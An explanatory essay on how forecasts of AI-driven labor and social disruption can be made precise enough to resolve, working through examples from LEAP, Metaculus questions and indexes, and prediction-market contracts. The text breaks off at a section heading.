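# Can forecasts of societal disruption from AI be made precise enough to resolve?

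## What it means for a forecast to resolve

Forecasters put a probability on a statement about the future. They forecast elections, interest rates and wars on public websites such as Metaculus and in government-funded tournaments. A forecast resolves when someone declares, after its date has passed, whether the statement was true. That person follows the resolution criteria, the written rules that specify which facts, sources and dates determine the answer.

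Predictions about what AI will do to society seldom come with rules for resolving them. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain that public debate about AI is full of bold claims but rarely produces forecasts precise enough to be proven false. The paper introduces LEAP, a repeated survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters. One of the bold claims it quotes is from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

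### Three claims about AI and society

Altman predicted "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away" in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 10, 2025. The prediction has no date, and it is not obvious what a class of jobs is. Suppose that in 2035 companies employ a tenth as many customer-support agents as they did in 2025. One reader could fairly say that a class of jobs went away, while another could fairly say that it shrank, because a tenth of the agents remain and new people supervise the software.

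Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has been more specific. In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. This forecast includes numbers and a deadline, but he later changed how he described what would happen to the jobs. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalled predicting that AI could "displace" half of them, and later in the essay he gave the same one to five years for half of them "being disrupted". A junior lawyer who used to draft contracts and now corrects a machine's drafts has a disrupted job but is still employed. The deadline is also uncertain, because five years from the interview ends in May 2030, while five years from the essay ends in January 2031.

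Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, used the broadest terms of the three. In an essay of August 26, 2026, quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that even under the best circumstances the transition to the AI era will be "one of the most turbulent times in human history". Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, quotes him on an upheaval "we are about to enter". Kitson (2026), in *Gates warns of major economic consequences of artificial intelligence*, reports that by October he was estimating around two decades of profound social and financial instability. Twenty years is easy to count, but instability can't be counted until someone picks a measure. "Most turbulent" also depends on the comparison period, because the bar is higher if that period includes the Black Death than if it starts in 1990.

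This kind of disagreement can arise before 2030. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, describes a July 2026 essay by Peter McCrory, who works for Amodei. McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's model, than among workers with less exposed jobs. But hiring of young people had softened in the jobs most exposed to AI. Two readers could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether disruption has begun. One who takes Amodei to have meant mass unemployment will find no sign of it, while one who takes "disrupted" literally may think disruption would begin with softer hiring of young people.

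McCrory's own forecast shows that predictions of little disruption can be as hard to resolve as predictions of a lot. He did not expect unemployment to be "noticeably higher" a year later, "at least not because of AI". It is unclear whether a rate of 5.1% in July 2027 would count as noticeably higher, or whose account should be accepted if companies blame AI for layoffs that a recession would have brought anyway.

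### Vague odds and vague events

These statements are vague in two ways, which need different remedies. Words such as "could", "may" and "likely" are vague about probability, and a forecast that something "could" happen can't be proved wrong by any outcome. Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can work out novel insights, and that 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world. Amodei says AI "could" displace half the jobs in one passage and "will disrupt" them in another, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted.

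The remedy for vague odds is to ask for a number. In the seminar *Edge Master Class 2015*, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, recounts how US intelligence agencies came to do this (Tetlock, 2015). They used to grade likelihood in words, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They moved to seven points, and then attached numbers to the seven labels.

Words such as "disruption", "turbulence" and "upheaval" don't specify an event, and adding a probability doesn't fix that. "An 80% chance of serious social disruption by 2035" leaves unclear what would count as serious disruption. "US unemployment may well pass 10% by May 2030" has a clear event but no exact probability, so we will eventually know whether it happened, even if nobody can score the forecaster's accuracy. Vagueness about the event is the harder problem, and it keeps most predictions of AI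 disruption from resolving.

### The parts of a question that can resolve

A question writer has to replace the vague idea in an interview remark with something observable that stands for it, so that a stranger could mark the result true or false. Researchers call this operationalization and the observable thing a proxy. Here is how it might work for the unemployment half of Amodei's 2025 prediction.

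| Part | In Amodei's prediction | In a question that can resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Unemployment spikes | The monthly unemployment rate reaches the threshold at least once |
| Threshold | 10–20% | 10.0% or more |
| Place | Presumably the United States | The United States |
| Date | One to five years | Any month from June 2025 to May 2030 |
| Source | None | The Bureau of Labor Statistics, seasonally adjusted, as first published |
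| Fallback | None | If the bureau drops the series, the OECD's rate for the US; failing that, annulment (no answer and no score) |

Every entry in the right-hand column is a decision that another writer could have made differently. Amodei might reasonably object that he never had a one-month spike in mind. The question also leaves out both his claim about entry-level jobs and AI itself, so a banking crash that pushed unemployment to 11% would resolve it as yes. Tetlock describes the general difficulty as a trade-off between rigor and relevance.

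Much of the advice in Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* concerns the bottom rows of such a table. Metaculus asks writers to consider borderline cases, name a backup source, and think about how the criteria would apply if something unforeseen happened. It strongly discourages changing the criteria after forecasting has begun, because that changes what the earlier forecasts were about. It also rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question seems important enough. Finding out whether AI disrupted the labor market could take a team of economists months, so a writer who wants a question that can be resolved in 15 minutes has to use a published figure and accept whatever it leaves out.

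A quick check on a draft is the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus credits to Tetlock. Hand the question to someone who can truly see the future. Could that person answer straight away, or would they have to ask what you meant? Metaculus offers some questions that struggle: whether the US will decline as a world power, whether two countries will be at war, whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its creators did not supply. A clairvoyant watching two armies shell each other would still need to know whether an undeclared "special military operation" counts as war. For American decline, Metaculus suggests asking instead whether the US will lose first place in the IMF's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether publicly held debt will pass 200% of GDP. (The dollar and debt questions, as Metaculus words them, have no date, so a careful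 clairvoyant would still ask "by when?")

Gates's forecast of turbulence fails the test badly. The clairvoyant could list every riot, bankruptcy and fallen government between now and 2046 and still not know whether these years were among the most turbulent in history. Waiting will not help, because the forecast lacks a standard for comparing the turbulence of different periods.

A question that passes the test may still be impossible to resolve, because the person resolving it, unlike a clairvoyant, cannot see inside a company's locked laboratory. This is why the table includes a row for a source.

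Good criteria can work even on a topic where people agree about almost nothing. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won a forecasting tournament run in the early 2010s by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. One question was whether French or Swiss medical teams investigating the death of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find evidence of polonium, a radioactive poison, in his remains. Some forecasters with strong views read this as "Did Israel kill Arafat?", answered no, and saw the question as an attack on Israel. The best forecasters considered the different ways polonium could have got into the body, of which an Israeli assassination was only one, and ended up on the higher side of "maybe". By Tetlock's account, the investigators did find evidence of polonium, which resolved the question without settling whether anyone had killed Arafat, or who. A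 question about 10% unemployment can be misread in the same way, since many people will take it to mean "Was Amodei right about AI?"

### Scoring a forecast

After a question resolves, someone can grade the forecasts. A common grade is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecaster's probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose that, on the unemployment question, a pessimist says 70% and a sceptic says 20%. If the rate reaches 10%, the pessimist scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the sceptic scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it does not, the pessimist scores 0.49 and the sceptic scores 0.04.

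Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Our pessimist, who believes 70%, can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by hedging to 50%, and 0.30 by claiming certainty. A formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true belief is called a proper scoring rule. Outside a tournament, incentives can reward exaggeration instead. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who took part in Tetlock's seminar, remarked that an analyst who says 95% and is right does fine, while one who says 100% and is right becomes the person everybody consults.

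These scores can't be calculated without a value for *o*. Suppose the pessimist and the sceptic each keep their earlier probability but apply it to a different statement, that AI will have disrupted half of entry-level white-collar jobs by January 2031. A judge who counts every job that has changed beyond recognition enters 1, and the pessimist wins by 0.09 to 0.64. If the judge counts only jobs that have gone, the outcome is 0 and the sceptic wins by 0.04 to 0.49. The ranking therefore depends on how the judge defines "disrupted". Entering 0.5 as a compromise wouldn't work, because it would give a perfect score of zero to a forecaster who had said 50% from the start and so committed to neither outcome.

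(Statisticians also use the word "resolution" for one component of the Brier score, the skill of giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. Tetlock's other name for it, discrimination, avoids confusion with the declaring of an answer.)

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Some predictions about AI are much easier to resolve than others, so it helps to know what a forecaster is predicting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, divides the arrival of a powerful AI system into three stages. The first, capability existence, begins when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second, operational deployment, comes when companies have put the ability into widely used products or workflows.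 The third, societal transformation, begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

The gaps between the stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for software, noting that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most valuable work as well as people do) by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right. Wording alone can also shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND report cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation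 of labor.

A narrow question about capability is the easiest to settle, because someone can run a test and publish the score. Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can establish broad capability, and they do not think "reaching AGI" resolves cleanly. Forecasting platforms have to substitute a narrower target, which is easier to reach, and they suspect that this makes the platforms' predicted dates earlier.

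To resolve a forecast about AI deployment, the resolver needs to know what millions of people are doing. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and the median expert said 18%. They had given the panel a comparison figure of 2% for late 2024, but a later version of the same source gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for that year. A reported share of 8% in 2030 could therefore be five times the 2024 share or only about 1.2 times.

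The raw figures improve again at the stage of transformation, since governments have counted the unemployed for generations. But to resolve a forecast from these figures, somebody has to decide how large a change is "significant" and then whether AI caused it, and either judgment can be as disputed as the original prediction.

Altman, Amodei and Gates all predicted transformation. Anyone who wants such a forecast to do more than express a mood has four options. They can ask one exact question about a figure that a statistical agency already publishes. They can write many exact questions, none of which captures disruption by itself, and combine the answers into an index. They can keep the vague wording and appoint people to judge, on the forecast's date, whether it describes what happened. Or they can gather forecasts and learn what they can from them without ever resolving them.

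## The case for single questions tied to published figures

People who run forecasting platforms tend to favor single, exact questions because they expect disruption to show up in published figures. If AI destroys jobs, fewer people will hold those jobs, and a statistical agency will record the decline. If AI makes companies far more productive, output per hour will rise. A prediction of upheaval that implies no change in any published number is hard to distinguish from a prediction that little will happen. They argue that forecasters should therefore name the number, the threshold and the date, and accept the result.

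In PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market* (2026), Karen Webster dismisses "AI is transforming healthcare" as "just more blah blah blah" and argues that contracts with a yes-or-no outcome "force everyone to get specific". Webster runs PYMNTS, a news and research company that supplies the data for such contracts, so she has an interest in their popularity. Her argument is still worth testing against the best questions of this kind.

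### How a precise question goes wrong

Metaculus recommends basing questions on numerical data that a reliable public source publishes regularly, and tells writers not to worry about being too pedantic in their definitions. A question's title has to match its fine print. Only Metaculus staff can resolve a question, so writers don't rule on their own. Metaculus also tries to avoid questions that give people a reason to cause harm, which complicates some of the most direct questions about upheaval. For example, asking whether protesters will burn down a data center by 2028 could give a forecaster who predicted it a reason to help make it happen.

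Even careful writers produce bad questions. The online guide *Best practices for question writing* sorts the common faults into types. Its examples come mostly from AI research, but questions about disruption can easily have the same faults.

The question "Will AI wipe out customer-service work by 2030?" has a fault the guide calls ambiguity, since "wipe out" could mean that the last human agent leaves or that most of them do. Ambiguity can remain even after a lot of checking. Murphy and colleagues asked the LEAP panel what share of classroom hours American schoolchildren would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. They had vetted the question extensively, but had to drop it from their analysis because forecasters had read it in opposing ways.

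Suppose the writer tries again with "Will a reputable study find that AI handles most customer-service work?" This is clearer but underspecified. The criteria don't cover the case where one study finds that AI handles most of the work in banks and another finds that it handles little in hospitals.

A question about the official headcount, such as "Will the number of US customer service representatives fall by half?", looks safer but risks a spurious resolution, in which an event fits the wording but isn't what the question was meant to capture. The number could halve because companies moved their call centers to Manila, or because the statistical agency reclassified half the agents under a new job title. The guide's example is a question about deaths in the disputed South China Sea, which a warship could settle by accidentally running over a fishing boat.

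A trivial pathway, where the outcome depends mainly on something the question writer doesn't care about, is harder to notice. For example, a good forecaster answering "How many large companies will blame AI for job cuts in their annual reports?" would study what lawyers and investor-relations departments advise, and could ignore what AI can do.

The threshold matters too, because forecasters will all give the same answer if it is badly chosen. One forecaster quoted on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a collection of forecasts about American work, notes that the number of photographic process workers took five years to fall by half, from 2010 to 2015, even though technology had more or less made the job obsolete. A question about whether customer service employment will halve by 2030 can't separate worried forecasters from calm ones if both groups put the chance near zero.

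The guide's last fault concerns incentives. In late October 2026, 168 people on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. They may well believe that, but a forecaster who privately believed 20% would have no reason to say so, because nobody would be alive to reward them if they were right.

### LEAP's question about jobs

LEAP's occupational employment question avoids most of these faults. Murphy and colleagues asked how much the number of US jobs in three groups of occupations would change between January 1, 2025 and two later dates, the first days of 2028 and 2031. Each group is a basket of occupations that stands for a larger kind of work:

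- White-collar: financial managers, human resources specialists, architects, lawyers, public relations specialists and software developers.
- Blue-collar: construction laborers, electricians, industrial machinery mechanics, welders, and maintenance and repair workers.
- Service: registered nurses, elementary school teachers, customer service representatives, waiters and waitresses, and childcare workers.

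The answer comes from Bureau of Labor Statistics data. If the Bureau has no figure for an occupation, the figure for the nearest broader category is used. If no credible reports are available, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, resolves the question with input from at least three labor statistics experts outside the panel.

Panelists also saw how each basket had changed from May 2023 to May 2024. White-collar jobs had grown by 1.61%, blue-collar jobs by 2.67% and service jobs by 0.44%. The small rise in service jobs was the net result of gains in some occupations and losses in others.

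| Service occupation | May 2023 | May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 3,175,390 | 3,282,010 | +3.4% |
| Elementary school teachers | 1,410,070 | 1,393,310 | −1.2% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,858,710 | 2,725,930 | −4.6% |
| Waiters and waitresses | 2,237,850 | 2,302,690 | +2.9% |
| Childcare workers | 497,450 | 520,180 | +4.6% |
| Whole basket | 10,179,470 | 10,224,120 | +0.44% |

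Customer service lost about 133,000 jobs in a year, but added jobs for nurses and waiters more than offset the loss. If chatbots are displacing anyone in this table, it is probably the customer service representatives, whose losses don't show in the basket's total.

The choice of basket matters as much as the choice of source. The official classification puts customer service representatives under office and administrative support, which many people would call white-collar work. Moving them from the service basket to the white-collar basket would make the same published figures show white-collar work shrinking by 0.83% before the forecast period begins, instead of growing by 1.61%. Service growth would rise from 0.44% to 2.42%.

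Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, calls this kind of fault misalignment, meaning that a question's wording diverges from its intent. If forecasters see the divergence coming, they answer the question as worded, and the person who asked learns little. For example, a panelist might expect AI to eliminate many call center jobs while an aging population needs more and more nurses. That panelist should forecast a small change in the service basket, and a reader could mistake them for a sceptic about AI.

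The criteria also don't specify a cause. A 4.6% fall in customer service jobs would count the same whether it came from AI, offshoring or companies cutting service. Amodei's warning was about entry-level jobs, but the baskets combine junior and senior workers, so a law firm that stopped hiring graduates while keeping its partners would barely change the count of lawyers.

There are also small slips of the kind that Metaculus' rules are meant to catch. The base date is January 1, 2025, but the employment figures shown to the panel are for May, and the criteria don't specify which year's May figure to use as the base. The panel also saw a misprinted blue-collar total for May 2024, of 4,530,000 jobs instead of about 4,178,000. The growth rate beside it, 2.67%, was correct, but a panelist who checked it against the totals would have got 11.3%.

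### LEAP's question about working hours

LEAP's question about the share of US work hours that generative AI assists relies on a survey-based estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Panelists gave 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts for the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. For 2030, the median expert's 25th percentile forecast was 9% and their 50th percentile forecast was 18%.

The Brier score needs a yes-or-no outcome, so percentile forecasts are scored differently. If a forecaster gives *x* as the value for percentile *τ*, and the outcome is *y*, the penalty is *τ*(*y* − *x*) when the outcome is higher than *x* and (1 − *τ*)(*x* − *y*) when it is lower. For a 25th-percentile answer of 9%, the penalty is 0.25 × 4 = 1 point if the outcome is 13%, and 0.75 × 4 = 3 points if it is 5%. A forecaster therefore minimizes the expected penalty by giving a number that they think the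 outcome has a 75% chance of exceeding.

The 2% baseline shown to the panel was out of date and inconsistent with the rest of the question. The question described it as the average of the study's range, but the range printed just above it was 1.3% to 5.4%, which has a midpoint of 3.35%. After the panel answered, Murphy and colleagues adopted 4.1%, the midpoint of the newest range.

A panelist who reached 18% by multiplying today's level by about nine would have answered 37% if they had seen the later baseline. Nobody can tell from the forecast alone whether a panelist reasoned that way.

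The figure may not be published in 2030 either. If the St. Louis study has no successor, the institute will pick a similar survey. If it finds none, it will ask the LEAP panelists for their best estimate at the time, so the question could be resolved by the people who forecast it rather than by an official source.

### Forecasts of work, and of life after AGI

Metaculus' labor hub has the broadest set of single questions on AI and jobs. Most of its occupation questions use the same Bureau of Labor Statistics data as LEAP, but they keep each occupation separate, so growth in nursing can't offset a fall in sales jobs. To address the reclassification problem, the criteria require the resolver to translate any new job categories back into those of 2025.

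As of December 5, 2026, each question on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* had between 25 and 63 forecasters. Far more people forecast the arrival of AGI, as the table shows (its AGI figures are from late October).

| Metaculus question | Median forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the first "weakly general" AI system | September 2027 | About 1,800 |
| Date of the first general AI system | November 2030 | About 1,900 |
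| US employment in 2035, compared with 2025 | −2.2% | 61 |
| US software developers in 2035, compared with 2025 | −10.4% | 61 |
| Unemployment among new US graduates in 2035 | 10.5% | 54 |
| Share of the US population in work five years after AGI | 39.7% | 28 |
| Annual world GDP growth five years after AGI | 7.4% | 35 |
| US inequality (Gini index) five years after AGI | 48.7 | 29 |

About 68 times as many people were forecasting when AGI would arrive as were forecasting American employment after it. Part of the gap must come from how prominent the AGI arrival questions are. Gil adds that on a site where people forecast more for interest than for money, even a clear question can attract few forecasters. The post-AGI questions also require patience from forecasters, because if AGI arrives on the median date, they will resolve in late 2035, and only if people agree that it has arrived.

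A few people can shift a forecast made by a group of 28, and the forecasts from these small groups don't fit together well. The median date for AGI is November 2030. If only 39.7% of adults were working five years later, instead of roughly 60% as in recent years, about a third of American jobs would have gone. Yet the median forecast for 2035 employment is a fall of just 2.2%. Part of the gap arises because AGI has about an even chance of coming after November 2030. But an even chance of AGI by then, and an even chance of losing a third of jobs within five years of it, still give roughly a one-in-four chance of losing a third of jobs by 2035. The labor forecasters put a one-in-four chance on losing 11.3% or more, so the two groups seem to disagree considerably about the same decade.

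Metaculus concedes that its labor questions do not mention AI as a cause. It has tried to make up for this through its forecasters' explanations, many of which name AI, and by comparing their forecasts with government projections. When Metaculus launched the hub, its forecasters expected employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, while the government projected growth of about 3%. Metaculus treats the government projections as a rough picture of a world with little or no AI. That reading is shaky because the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't intend the projections as a forecast and discusses how AI might affect them.

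Conditional questions are a cleverer way to estimate AI's effect. Metaculus also asks what employment will be if AI stops improving on standard tests, and the median answer for 2035 is growth of 0.7%. The difference from −2.2%, about three percentage points, is one estimate of the effect forecasters expect from further AI progress, though some of it may reflect who answered, since different people answered the two questions. But platforms normally annul a conditional question when its condition fails. If AI keeps improving, nobody will find out how accurate the stagnation forecast was, so nobody will be able to check the estimate of AI's effect that depends on it.

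Some questions are about a sudden shock rather than a long decline. In June 2026, 11 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 6% chance that employment in finance and professional services would fall by more than 1% in any single month before 2030. A pandemic could cause such a fall within weeks, and the question would resolve as yes. It would resolve as no if employment fell by a steady 0.5% a month, even though that would remove about 16% of the jobs in three years.

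### Contracts on what a survey will find

On August 31, 2026, PYMNTS and the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com announced a two-year exclusive partnership to offer contracts on AI disruption, which would let people trade on this kind of question with real money. Trading was to begin in September on OG Prediction Markets, an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. PYMNTS promised more than 20 contracts at the start, on subjects such as consumer behavior, workforce change and retail, with about 25 more each quarter. On its promotional page, *The AI Prediction Market*, the figures are more than 50 at launch and 50 more each quarter. If a contract pays a dollar when its statement proves true, a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%.

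Every contract settles on data that PYMNTS gathers. It surveys about 4,000 American adults a month and 500 companies a quarter, and extracts figures from corporate filings. Its *Settlement Source Documentation* sets stricter rules than anything on Metaculus. PYMNTS fixes the survey wording, the threshold and the rounding before a contract opens. Two researchers work out the result separately and must agree. The first figure delivered is final, even if it is later corrected, and a contract on a subgroup is void if too few people in it respond. PYMNTS employees may not trade the contracts.

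These precautions guard against manipulation. Gil recounts a contract on how often Soulja Boy would tweet in a given week. Someone tipped the rapper a couple of hundred dollars during a livestream and offered more if he deleted tweets. He deleted many, and at least one trader made $30,000 on the contract. Bribing thousands of anonymous survey respondents would be much harder, as PYMNTS argues.

The rules ensure that a contract has an answer, but not that the answer precisely measures what Americans do. PYMNTS gives a hypothetical contract on whether at least 15% of adults will report some behavior. Of 3,894 usable responses, a weighted 15.73% report it, so the contract settles as yes. PYMNTS describes the margin as not close. But even a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.1573 × 0.8427 ÷ 3,894) ≈ 0.011), and weighting usually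 makes it wider, so the true share could easily be below 15%.

The contract is about the result of PYMNTS' next survey, so that isn't a defect. Webster says the market will show investors "what our research will find before it sees the light of day". The time horizon is also short, because PYMNTS lists recurring contracts afresh each month or quarter and re-centers their thresholds. Someone who expects twenty years of instability can bet on only one month or quarter at a time.

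### What a narrow question can do

Although most of these questions could fairly be called trivial beside the upheaval that Gates expects, their defenders rightly point out that a narrow forecast can be proved wrong, unlike a vague prediction of turbulence. If someone says that customer service will lose 30% of its jobs by 2031 and it loses 5%, they have been wrong in public by a known amount.

Exact questions also make faults easier to see. Simple arithmetic was enough to find the customer service losses inside LEAP's service basket, and anyone can now write a question about those workers alone. Murphy and colleagues intend to repeat some questions each year and improve them as they go. Exact figures also exposed the clash between Metaculus' two pictures of 2035. The two groups could have missed their disagreement if one had predicted "major disruption" and the other "gradual change".

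The argument's weak point is its assumption that disruption must change a number somebody already publishes. Webster doesn't accept this. She argues that much of AI's effect consists of things that stop happening, such as doctor's appointments that people don't book because a chatbot answered their question. She proposes creating a new number by surveying people about what they did. This keeps the forecasting questions exact, but gives whoever designs the survey a large say in what counts as disruption.

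A failed forecast also counts little against a forecaster who didn't accept the number beforehand. Amodei chose 10–20% unemployment himself, so if the rate never passes 5% before May 2030, people will reasonably hold that against him, even though he said "could". Gates has named no figure, so if someone else picks nurses and waiters as the test of his forecast, he can dismiss the result.

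## The case for combining many precise questions

Gates could reasonably refuse to be judged by any single figure. Over two decades of instability, unemployment could stay low if displaced workers took worse jobs, and wages could stay high if the main trouble was riots and failing governments. Supporters of combined questions accept that no single number measures disruption, but they think a well-chosen set can capture it. A fall in call center work, a bad year for graduates and a wave of strikes each have many possible explanations, but if all three happened together, few people would deny that there had been disruption.

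### Clusters and decompositions

Tetlock's version of this idea is the question cluster, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a way to ease the trade-off between rigor and relevance. Each question in a cluster has an exact answer and its own link to a larger outcome that is too distant or vague to resolve directly. Their example is a "4th Industrial Revolution", in which rapid progress in AI causes major dislocations in white-collar labor markets by about 2040. In 2015, experts nominated three early warning signs of this outcome. They had to look for signs that would correlate strongly with it but only weakly with each other.

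The weak correlation between indicators makes their average a better predictor of the outcome. If each of *k* indicators has a correlation of *r* with the outcome, any two have a correlation of *s* with each other, and all are on a common scale, then their average has a correlation of *r*√(*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*s*)) with the outcome. With three indicators and *r* = 0.4, this is 0.69 if the indicators are uncorrelated with each other. If *s* is 0.8, it is 0.43, barely more than the 0.4 from a single indicator.

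Nobody can measure *r* for something that has never happened, of course. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the simplest clusters rest on informed observers' hunches. (A more demanding method is the subject of McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, who had experts build small probability networks out of informative questions.)

Issue decomposition, devised by the forecasting company Cultivate Labs and used by the RAND Forecasting Initiative, starts from the vague question. As Metaculus describes it, analysts break a top-level question into drivers, then sub-drivers, and finally forecasting questions, or "signals". For the question "Will AI disrupt American society by 2035?", an analyst might name job loss as a driver, the disappearance of entry-level work as a sub-driver, and whether unemployment among new graduates will pass 10% as a signal. A second driver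 might be political backlash, with strikes against automation as a sub-driver and the number of workers on strike as a signal.

The tree makes omissions easier to spot. If all of an analyst's signals fall under job loss, for example, the analyst has clearly overlooked politics. However, the tree doesn't specify how to combine the answers.

### How a Metaculus index works

Metaculus built its indexes to combine precise questions about subjects that are hard to define. Its staff had been struggling with questions such as "Will we be ready for AGI in 2030?", where, Metaculus wrote, a clear definition "threatens to lose key details we care about". The solution in *Announcing Indexes* is to leave "readiness" undefined and have an index author, either a person or a group, choose precise questions that together indicate how ready we are. The author gives each question a weight, based on how informative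 it is compared with the others, and a direction, which determines whether a yes raises or lowers the index.

The questions in Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* came from a workshop at The Curve, an AI conference, in November 2024. Participants had to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and name three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before then.

Participants spent the rest of the workshop making the questions more specific, debating them and narrowing the list. They argued about what readiness consists of and about which questions overlapped, since a question adds little if another in the set already covers it. They also disagreed about how likely each event was, which affected whether it belonged on the list, because an oracle question is wasted if you think you already know the answer. Finally, each participant distributed ten points among the questions, which left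 eight.

According to Metaculus, two questions tied for the most points. One was about legislation requiring outside audits, transparency and compliance with responsible scaling policies (AI companies' own written rules on the safeguards that more capable models need), and the other was about a public list of AI safety incidents. Another question was about whether, before January 2, 2030, a global treaty will create ways to distribute the benefits of AI. Metaculus was still finalizing that question when it published the index page.

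The index runs from −100 to 100. Metaculus describes its value as the weighted average of the component questions, without printing a formula. One that fits the description is

100 × Σ *w*(2*p* − 1) ÷ Σ|*w*|

where *p* is the forecast probability of a yes and *w* is the question's weight, with a minus sign if a yes should lower the index. The term 2*p* − 1 converts a probability into a number between −1 (certainly no) and 1 (certainly yes), with an even chance at 0. Dividing by the total of the weights, with their signs ignored, keeps the result within the scale.

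Here is the calculation for an invented disruption index made up of three questions, all with a deadline at the end of 2030. A higher score means more disruption.

| Question | Weight | Probability | 2*p* − 1 | Weight × (2*p* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will customer service jobs fall by a third? | 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Will unemployment among new graduates pass 10%? | 3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
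| Will the median wage rise by 5% after inflation? | −2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Total | 10 (ignoring signs) | | | −1.0 |

Dividing −1.0 by 10 and multiplying by 100 gives an index of −10, so these forecasters lean slightly toward calm. As each question resolves, its probability becomes 1 or 0. If customer service jobs fall by a third, graduate unemployment stays below 10% and wages stagnate, the total is 5 − 3 + 2 = 4 and the index finishes at 40.

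Metaculus calls the current value "in some sense" a forecast of the final one. Under this formula, the current value is exactly the average of the possible final values, each weighted by how likely the forecasters think it is.

### What can go wrong with the score

The weights are a judgment, and they can change the sign of the result. Someone who cares mainly about call centers might choose 8, 1 and −1 instead of 5, 3 and −2. The index would then move from −10 to +8 without any disagreement about the three probabilities.

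The choice of questions can matter even more, since a question left off the list has a weight of zero. People at a conference on AI policy gave their highest weights to a law on AI companies and a register of AI incidents. Trade union officials might have asked about unemployment insurance. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* raises this worry about a different index, on whether American democracy will erode. Metaculus built that index with Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, and the post raises the question of whether the group is as nonpartisan as it says.

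Good news on one question also cancels bad news on another. The invented index would finish at zero if customer service jobs collapsed while graduates found work and wages rose, or if call centers kept their staff while graduates went without work and wages stagnated. A reader who saw only the score couldn't tell which had occurred. The yes-or-no format loses some detail too, because a 34% fall in customer service jobs counts the same as a 90% fall.

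Correlated questions count the same development more than once. Two of the democracy index's 40 questions, in the list that Bright Line Watch published, are about favors that follow a $1 million payment to a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president. One favor is federal approval of a $5 billion merger, and the other is a $100 million benefit from a cabinet agency. These are different events, but a president who tolerated one would probably tolerate the other. An index of AI disruption would have the same problem with unemployment, total employment and claims for jobless benefits, because one recession could move all three. If each were worth 2 points out of 10, that recession could determine 6 of the 10 points.

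A score near zero is especially hard to interpret. With eight equally weighted questions, the index is 0 if forecasters give each a 50% chance, but also if they are certain that four will resolve as yes and four as no. In the second case, the final score is bound to be 0. In the first, it has a standard deviation of about 35 points if the questions are independent, and it will be either −100 or 100 if they all resolve the same way. Publishing the likely spread of final scores beside the average would distinguish these cases. But to calculate the spread, Metaculus would need to know how forecasters think the questions are related, and forecasters don't reveal that by answering them one at a time.

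The oracle prompt pushes an index toward zero, because participants avoided questions whose answers they thought they knew, and questions with uncertain answers tend to have probabilities nearer to 50%. If everyone at the workshop had been sure that governments would fail to retrain displaced workers in time, that would have been a good reason to think the world unready, but the question would have stayed off the list because no one needed an oracle to answer it. A change in the index is therefore probably more informative than its level. Metaculus reports both the current value and the change over the past week.

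The resulting questions also don't fully match the prompt. Participants had to assume that AGI arrives in 2030, but the treaty question doesn't include that condition, and AGI may well come later. Governments that saw AGI coming might negotiate much faster, so the overall chance of a treaty could be well below the chance if AGI were about to arrive, which is the probability that matters for readiness.

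### The reply that open weights invite correction

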